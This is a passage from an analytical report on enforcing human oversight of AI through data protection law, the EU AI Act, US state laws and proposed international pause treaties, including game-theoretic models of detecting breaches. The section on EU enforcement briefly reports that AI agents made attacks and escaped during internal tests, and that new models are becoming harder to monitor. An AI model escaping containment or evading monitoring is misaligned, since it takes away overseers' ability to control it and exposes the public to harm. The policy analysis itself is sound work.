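A legislature can impose penalties that antitrust law may stop AI companies from agreeing to among themselves. It can also bind the person who removes an approval step, usually a manager or an engineer, whereas a treaty binds governments. The country where that person works has inspectors who can demand records, judges who can order a company to stop, and officials who can seize its money if it refuses. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention relied on such powers when they required every member to make the forbidden conduct a crime under its own law. China's police likewise closed the illegal CFC-11 plants under Chinese law.

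Some laws already restrain delegation, though no legislature passed them to carry out an agreement between rivals.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in every member state since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company may still automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, it is necessary for a contract or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to review the decision. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

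A dispute over a German woman's loan application tested when a decision counts as "solely" automated. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculated how likely she was to repay, and a lender refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise, the lender could have blamed the score and SCHUFA could have denied making a decision.

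Uber closed the accounts of some drivers whom its software had flagged for possible fraud, and said that its staff had checked the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal could hear the drivers' case because Uber runs its European business from the Netherlands. In April 2023 it ruled largely for the drivers and found that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic. Six months later another Dutch court set a penalty of €584,000, about nine minutes of Uber's revenue, because the company had still not properly explained its decisions about two of the drivers.

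In both cases the judges assessed what people had actually done, not just whether the process formally included a human step. Approval by an officer with two seconds to decide on each shot would probably fail the Amsterdam court's test, though data protection law does not cover air defence. Negotiators could draw on these rulings for a more precise phrase than "a human involved".

### Human oversight in the AI Act

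The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. It lists "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Developers must design systems for these uses so that a person can understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

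These duties do not stop a machine from deciding, because an overseer who could reverse every decision may let them all stand. In that respect the duties are weaker than Article 22, but they apply before anyone complains and cover many systems that only advise a human.

The duties would have applied from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now August 2028. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells recruitment software to private employers in November 2027 could therefore leave human oversight out of it for years,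 although Article 22 would still apply to the employers' decisions.

Since February 2025, a stricter rule in the EU AI Act has barred police from using AI to predict, solely from a profile of a person, that they will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts. Breaking one of the Act's outright bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

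### Dismissal by software in California

In September 2026 California passed a law that forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they dismiss or discipline someone. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces its text. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the system's output, using personnel files, witness interviews or the data behind the output. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person reviewed the decision.

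The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager five hours at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $300, so an employer concerned only with the penalty would have no financial reason to do the review unless it expected at least a 60% chance of detection. State officials can also ask a court for an order to stop the violations, punitive damages and legal costs, which could make a large employer more careful. Once they show that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it either complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

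Detection will still be hard, because an employer that hides its use of the software is unlikely to send the notice that would reveal it. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on firms that used even "the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. The earlier bill covered hiring and promotion as well as dismissal. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that it also covered independent contractors, whom the new law leaves out. The new law therefore doesn't protect drivers who work for an app as contractors, as most of Uber's drivers in California do.

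### Rules for the developers of advanced AI

The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

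The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if turnover is below €500 million. A developer can be fined for withholding information as well as for breaking the main rules.

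In the United States, three states have passed laws on advanced AI. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits. The three laws are aimed at developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. New York's law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature first voted for maximum penalties of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

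None of these laws requires a person to make any decision in AI research. California's comes close indirectly, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company whose framework promises human approval therefore breaks the law if it secretly stops seeking that approval. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

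### What regulators had done by December 2026

The Commission sent its first formal questions in late August. It asked leading developers about safety, security and outside evaluation. It also sent questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

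In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks by their AI agents. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

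Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, it had only asked questions and had fined nobody under these rules. A formal case would begin about half a year after the July attack on Hugging Face.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during research. Their reading seems sensible, since the Act's duty to reduce risk covers risks that arise while a company develops a model. Whether the Act covers internal research matters a great deal for delegation, because a company that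 handed its research to AI would do so internally, long before it had a product to sell.

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In November, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company has used. Truthful detection would remove that weakness but would not settle what the research exemption means.

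European data protection regulators have a longer record. In 2021 the Italian regulator fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, €2.6 million, partly because its riders could not get a person to review automated decisions about them. In 2024 it fined the company another €5 million and found that riders still lacked this protection.

### When a fine is only a price

Foodinho may not have weighed the first fine against the cost of more staff, but a company that did could easily have decided to carry on. Consider a lender with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion that employs 600 people, at €50,000 a year each, to review the refusals its software recommends. Dismissing them would save €30 million a year. Suppose the law requires the reviews and caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €60 million. As with the fare dodger in the first section, cheating pays if the saving is larger than the expected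 fine. If the chance of detection in a given year is 25%, the expected fine is at most €15 million, and the lender gains by cheating. Keeping the reviewers is worthwhile only if the lender expects at least a 50% chance of detection.

That assumes the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. If the lender expects to pay €20 million, it does better to cheat even if it is certain to be caught, because the fine is less than it saves by operating without reviewers.

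Delay has a similar effect. The lender's savings grow by €30 million every year the breach goes undetected, while the maximum fine stays at €60 million. If a regulator proves the breach after three years, the lender has saved €90 million and keeps at least €30 million after paying the fine. A legislature could avoid this by tying the fine to the gain, for example by taking back everything the lender saved and adding a penalty.

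Suppose the regulator can also bar the lender from the EU for a year, and the lender makes €80 million a year in profit there.

| What happens if the lender is caught | Loss | Chance of detection needed to deter a one-year breach |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of €20 million | €20 million | no level is enough |
| Maximum fine | €60 million | 50% |
| Maximum fine and a year's exclusion from the EU | €140 million | 21% |

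A fine of three per cent of annual turnover equals about eleven days of sales, which for the largest AI developers is small compared with what a lead over rivals might be worth. A developer that expected to gain several weeks on its competitors by removing human approval from its research might well accept the fine. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion from that market would cost it 73 days of sales.

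But excluding a product also hurts the Europeans who use it. If a hospital has built its records system on a model, withdrawing the model could do more immediate harm than the breach did, so the developer may doubt that the Commission would go through with the exclusion. A threat to keep a new model off the market is more believable, because nobody depends on it yet.

Italy has shown that the threat of losing a market can work. At the end of March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The company restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. Restoring human approval throughout a research programme would be far more burdensome than these changes, and a developer whose product was taken off the market could still keep what it had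 already learned.

### Firms from countries that signed nothing

These laws apply to foreign companies even if their governments never agreed to them. The AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the law firm Cooley. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's questions in August, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site. If a company from Westland, the neighbour that signed nothing in the earlier examples, sold recruitment software in the EU, it would have to follow EU rules on human oversight.

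This is easier to arrange than the trade bans of the Montreal Protocol because the EU needs no treaty and does not have to treat Westland differently from any other country. The condition applies to the product, so a compliant Westland company loses nothing.

Some companies also apply EU rules to customers elsewhere because a single version of a product is cheaper to run. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". The effect is probably weak for delegation, because software can easily send European cases to a human reviewer and decide the rest automatically. Westland's company could comply in Europe without having a person review any applications from Westland's own citizens.

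A country can enforce its law against a foreign company only if the company has something to lose there. Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool to search them. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, and the earlier fines had not changed its conduct by the time the Dutch regulator announced its own in 2024. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the directors personally liable, which might at least limit where they could travel.

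A large AI developer with European offices and customers is in a weaker position than Clearview to resist a fine, but its own government may help it. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that the planned investigations could increase tensions with the United States. If the US government responded to a fine with tariffs, the EU would have to weigh the harm to its trade with the United States against the benefit of penalizing one company's breach.

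### Where governments exempt themselves

The AI Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's law on dismissals exempts automated systems that an employer reasonably needs to fulfil a federal defence contract. No rule in this section would apply to Southland's air-defence batteries.

Outside the armed forces, courts can restrain a government that obeys their rulings. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that searched linked records for people likely to commit welfare fraud, and the government did not appeal. The Dutch data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. That fine moved money from one public budget to another, so the publicity probably mattered more. Germany and Austria generally do not allow such fines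 against public authorities. California's law on dismissals covers state and local government as employers.

Governments may also protect companies they regard as national champions. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied against strict rules. The Act leaves the supervision of such models to the Commission, which makes it harder for France to be lenient with a French company. Neither the United States nor China has a body above it that could supervise its AI companies.

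Rivals can rely on one another's courts only to a limited extent. If Southland promises that its laws will keep people in charge of AI research, Northland has to trust Southland to prosecute a company whose breach may be putting Southland ahead. China's government had good reason to act against the makers of CFC-11, but a government that wants to win a race in AI has much less reason to punish the company leading it.

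### Delay and repeal

Lawmakers can also postpone or weaken a law before it has any effect, as with the 16-month postponement in Europe. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices. xAI and the US Justice Department had challenged the original, but no court had yet ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

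The federal government has tried to override other state laws too. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. Congress has been less willing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. After the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, a sponsor of a federal bill on advanced AI proposed that the bill leave stricter state laws in force.

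At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised another proposal, which would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that differing state rules are expensive for small companies and could drive some services out of a state. Both concerns are reasonable, and a strong national law would address both.

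If Southland repealed its rule on human approval, the repeal would at least be public, so Northland could learn of it from the newspapers without an inspector. A treaty could require each side to keep such a law in force, which would make repeal itself a breach. Southland's courts could no longer help after a repeal, so Northland would need one of the other ways to impose consequences for the breach.

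### Heavier fines and voluntary schemes

Heavier fines can strengthen a weak law by deterring cheating. A well-known objection to using them in schemes that are voluntary for companies is that they also make joining riskier, because an honest member may be fined by mistake.

Suppose a company gains €30 million a year by joining a scheme and keeping its rules, and could gain another €30 million by secretly breaking them. An auditor catches a cheater half the time and wrongly accuses an honest member 5% of the time. Cheating raises the chance of a fine by 45 percentage points, so the fine must exceed about €67 million to deter it. The fine must also stay below €600 million, because an honest member expects to lose 5% of it each year and would otherwise do better by staying out.

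The range of fines that would both deter cheating and attract members shrinks as detection gets worse. If the auditor catches only 10% of cheaters, the fine has to exceed €600 million to deter them, which is too large to attract members. If the auditor never accuses an honest member, honest members never pay, so the scheme can threaten a fine of any size. A company might still stay out because it feared breaking a vague rule by accident, or because it planned to cheat.

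The objection has much less force against a law that companies cannot opt out of. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Arab48, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, while Meta refused. Meta faces the same maximum fines as the signatories, so heavier fines would give it more reason to sign. Adding fines to the White House accord would be more likely to keep companies away, because a company could avoid them by not signing.

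A company can avoid a compulsory law only by leaving the market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Heavier fines could lead more companies to withhold products. Europeans would then lose access to them, while the companies could keep removing human approval wherever the law did not apply.

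## Proposed pauses in AI development and what would follow a breach

A company that withholds its products from Europe can still automate its research in California or Beijing. Some researchers therefore propose treaties that would stop every country from building AI systems beyond a certain level of capability. The limits would also cover research that AI systems carry out themselves. Such a treaty would not restrict which decisions people may hand to existing systems, so a country could comply with it and still let its weapons fire without human approval.

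Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can spot a software update that removes an approval step.

### A halt led by the United States and China

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It aims to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

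The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
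| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s together | Only in declared, monitored buildings |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Banned or supervised |

The ceiling is low, at about a third of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not build better ones.

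The ban on research exists because better methods make the ceiling less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years at that rate of improvement, a model of the same quality would need only a ninth as many operations, which the same chips could perform in under 12 weeks. The draft lets people keep 16 H100s unmonitored.

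The institute's team wanted the halt to come before AI systems could do much AI research themselves. Once they can, inspectors have to monitor how people use trained models as well as the training of new ones, which is far more intrusive. In August 2025 the team thought existing models had not obviously reached this point. A year later, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Under a treaty signed now, inspectors would probably have to distinguish chips doing AI research from chips answering customers' questions, which is nearly as hard as finding out who made a decision.

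### From a complaint to an attack

The draft treats a suspected breach in stages:

1. A member that suspects a breach notifies the country concerned, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the member may ask the treaty's Executive Council for help, including an inspection of the suspected site. The country concerned must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision.
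3. If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.
4. Members try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, or sooner in an emergency, a member may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

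A member that attacks must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. A member with credible evidence does not need permission to attack, but the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

A complaint could lead to an inspection in little more than a week if the Council acted at once, while the snapback procedure against Iran took at least 65 days. But the United States and China are the Council's only initial members, it takes such decisions by consensus, and the draft does not exclude an accused country from the vote. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself, much as permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties. The second and third stages would work between the two countries that matter most only if the accused one cooperated.

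*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published on the website for the same institute's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem. A majority of its 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the Security Council, can order an inspection, so an accused superpower could be outvoted. This makes the treaty easier to enforce, but harder to sign because both superpowers would have to accept the judgment of a body they did not control.

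### Why the draft needs nearly every country

Most agreements can tolerate a few outsiders. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think an agreement on superintelligence could not survive one country staying out or leaving, because a dangerous system built anywhere would threaten everyone.

By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So a holdout like Westland would gain an advantage over its neighbours and could also defeat the purpose of the whole treaty.

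Members would put pressure on outsiders mainly by denying them chips. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country that had not joined. They would also need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips, including the processors in ordinary phones. If that failed, members could stop outsiders from renting AI chips over the internet or using AI services. Countries that joined would get access to chips under supervision.

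Each sale of chip-making machines, even to a member country, would need the agreement of the whole Council, because a country might otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

### How far chip controls reach

The few companies that control the supply chain for AI chips have unusual power. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms make most of the special memory that AI chips need.

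The United States has used this power against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment. It has revised the rules repeatedly, tightening them again in November 2026. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to Chinese buyers.

These controls have made AI development in China harder without stopping it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits of the time. Chinese firms have also rented restricted chips abroad, and smugglers have brought some into China. Huawei sells its own AI chips.

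Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. DeepSeek reached three times the draft's ceiling with a cluster of about 2,000 weaker chips, so a breach of the draft might go undetected.

The controls would work better under the draft than they do now, because China would help to enforce them. It would have to stop its own companies from selling to outsiders, and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Westland has no chip industry, so it would struggle to make chips it could not buy. It could still use the chips it already had, though these usually last only a few years.

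Denying chips is a much weaker response to a breach by China itself, which is already denied some chips and is building its own supply. Relaxing the chip controls might do more good, as part of an exchange like the one described in the section on Iran.

### War, exit and political will

Scher and colleagues defend the use of force by pointing to the attacks on Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would risk a nuclear war. A government whose territory had just been attacked would probably give little weight to a promise not to retaliate, so neither superpower has much reason to believe the other would use force against it under the treaty.

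*The Manhattan Trap* argues that an unrestrained race could also lead to war. A nuclear power that expects a rival's superintelligence to disable its nuclear deterrent might attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. War would therefore remain possible without the treaty, but the treaty would give members a legal excuse for attacks they might otherwise hesitate to launch.

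The right to leave is another difficulty. Under the institute's draft, a country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. After it leaves, it can still be attacked if it works towards superintelligence. These terms rule out the kind of lawful withdrawal that five countries made from the landmine ban. But a government might never join a treaty that required it to give up its AI industry in order to leave, especially since its main rival would help decide where the chips went.

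Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest builders have needed about four months to finish a data centre. If an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up and started building one, members would need to be free of the treaty by the time it was ready. He also warns that countries are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little control over their own affairs. His shorter notice period makes joining easier, but it also lets a member leave before the others have had much time to respond.

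Finke assumes that the great powers would have little material reason to comply and would keep the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. Iklé trusted reputational damage least among the consequences of a breach. Finke himself notes that a good reputation's value depends on whether countries with advanced AI will still gain from trading with others.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest a gradual approach, starting with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and finally limits. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resemble the early steps. Neither imposes any limits, and both governments would have to become much more frightened of AI before they accepted the remaining steps.

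### A pause as a game between two rivals

A country could respond to another's breach of a pause by restarting its own AI development rather than attacking. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when the threat of a restart would sustain the pause.

His model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They consider pausing work on more capable AI for 36 months while continuing research on safety. The game runs as follows:

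1. The leader proposes how much monitoring there should be. If the follower refuses, both countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country secretly decides whether to pause or advance.
4. If only one of them advances, the monitoring may produce a finding. The finding is always true, and everyone learns of it.
5. If the finding comes in time, the country that paused chooses whether to restart or keep waiting.

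Each country has four possible outcomes. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control over the strategic advantage from AI is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both advance, each can expect half of that control. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
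| It advances while the other waits | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The threat to restart development is credible because a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. The rival knows this in advance. Unlike distant furniture shops in a boycott, the country benefits from imposing the penalty.

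Under the condition from the first section, a detection chance of about 32% is then enough to deter cheating, because the temptation is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7, the loss from a response is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, and 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 0.32. Detection has to come within the response window, which Gan takes to be the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. He assumes that restarting after that comes too late.

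At the start of the pause this window is 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind. Most of the follower's progress comes from learning the leader's discoveries. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research. Scher and colleagues' estimate that an American pause would buy about six months may therefore be too pessimistic.

With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of catching a cheater requires monitoring that would take about 31 months on average to catch one. This is lax in one respect, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It still deters a rational government, which would not want to take the gamble even though it would usually succeed. A leader who overrated his chances or valued victory more highly than Gan assumes might take it.

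Governments that feared a successful breach could buy more monitoring, but only up to a point. They would need about six times as much to limit a cheater's chance of success to 10%. That would cost each country in the example about 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth to it. Neither would willingly pay more than 1.5, the difference in value between pausing together and racing. That amount buys a detection chance of about 49% at the start.

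### How more computing power shortens the response window

During the pause both countries keep installing chips, for example to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A country that begins cheating in the second year starts from the same model it had on the first day, but has far more chips to improve it with. The follower therefore needs less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

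A shorter window requires more frequent findings to keep the detection chance at 32%, and more monitoring costs more.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In the model, racing is worth 1.0 to each country. The value of the pause falls to that level at month 18.9, when the window is just under seven months. Inspectors with enough money could still deter cheating after that date, but neither government would want to pay for it. Cooperation therefore ends about halfway through the planned pause, without anyone having cheated.

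The same delay in discovering a breach can matter more later in a pause. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breach that began on the first day, the leader can still respond. If the breach began at month 12, the follower will have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors discover it.

A delay in restarting has a similar effect. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to resume development, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. A government that had to reassemble its research teams or persuade its parliament might well take longer.

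Halving the assumed cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, when the planned restart is so close that a cheater could not catch up before it. The treaty could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5 by making the pause safer and so more valuable to both.

As another remedy, the institute's draft lets its Council cap the annual production of AI chips. In Gan's model the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a cap would slow the shrinking and a complete stop in production would halt it. But there would be fewer chips for hospitals, businesses and everyone else who uses AI for permitted purposes.

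### What the dates depend on

The payoffs are illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries in the model would never agree to a pause. The 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The result that a pause becomes harder to enforce as chips accumulate is more useful and follows from much weaker assumptions.

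Gan makes a more debatable assumption that the paused leader loses its position once the follower overtakes it. But in his own simulation, when the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader restarts with many more chips and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower much in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it to disable the leader's weapons.

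The follower is also very weak. It does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and it depends on the leader for the rest. That seems far too low for China. A follower with half the leader's computing power and no help from the leader's discoveries would need only six months to catch up at the start of the pause, which is too short for the agreement to begin. Two equally advanced countries could cooperate only if a cheater needed a long lead before it could do anything decisive. If it needed 12 months, cooperation would last until month 12.4, and if it needed six, cooperation could never start.

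The benefits of pausing also depend on whether the first country to reach the most advanced level can make the other's AI harmless too. If it can, a 24-month pause that both countries respect cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% in Gan's simulations. If the follower instead continues afterwards with its own poorly studied systems, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

### Is the fear of a race enough?

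If *The Manhattan Trap* is right that states which trust each other do not want to race, many of these measures may be unnecessary. The paper on chips with built-in controls, described in the first section, also relies on the fear of a race. Its states might be tempted to cheat, but the prospect that the race would resume if they were caught deters them.

Which view applies depends on how dangerous governments think it is to advance alone, as Gan's example can show. He puts that risk at 20%, and at that level a government gains by cheating if nobody notices. Above 34%, advancing alone would be worth less than pausing together, so no government would be tempted to cheat. Even then, each country would need confidence that the other was pausing too, as Northland and Southland did in the section on the Shenzhen understanding.

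Fear of a race can also weaken the threat to restart development. Suppose advancing alone still carries a 20% risk, but governments come to see a race as much more dangerous than Gan's 40%. Once the risk of racing passes about 53%, the injured country prefers to keep waiting even after catching the cheater, because restarting would recover some control over the future but make catastrophe too likely. The cheater then keeps its gain of 3.2, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

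When Gan uses the risks from his own simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less deadly. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

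*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore most convincing if governments fear their own AI as much as they fear a rival's. The country most likely to cheat is the one that thinks it can control the AI it builds, and that country will also worry least about a race. Scher and colleagues keep the use of force as an option partly because of such governments.

Threatening to end the whole agreement also works badly against small breaches. Suppose a country trains one model slightly above the limit, raising its own payoff from 2.5 to 2.7 and cutting its rival's to 2.3. A renewed race would leave the rival with 1.0, so it would probably complain but stay in the agreement, and the first country could then breach the limit again.

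Chips that need permission to run might allow a more limited response to a breach. Scher and colleagues mention remote switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and licences that several countries would have to renew. Finke describes a similar arrangement in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure. A member could turn off a cheater's training cluster within minutes and leave the rest of the treaty in place, so the response window would matter much less.

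No country has chips with a lock that lets a rival government switch them off, at least not at the scale a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and a year after that estimate appeared they knew of no significant progress. The switch would not affect older or smuggled chips without the lock. It would also let each government shut down services that its rival's hospitals and banks relied on, during a dispute unrelated to AI. A government that feared this would have good reason to keep some unlocked chips in reserve, which would itself breach the treaty.

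## What experiments and large samples of treaties show

People remember the treaties that collapsed or succeeded spectacularly, so lessons drawn from a few famous cases may not hold in general. Experiments and large samples are harder to cherry-pick. Researchers have paid strangers to play games in which cheating is profitable, changing one rule at a time, and have counted outcomes across hundreds of treaties and sanctions.

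The laboratory games are well suited to testing what detection achieves by itself. A computer reports what the players did without making mistakes, which gives them something close to truthful detection.

### Talk and fines in a shared resource

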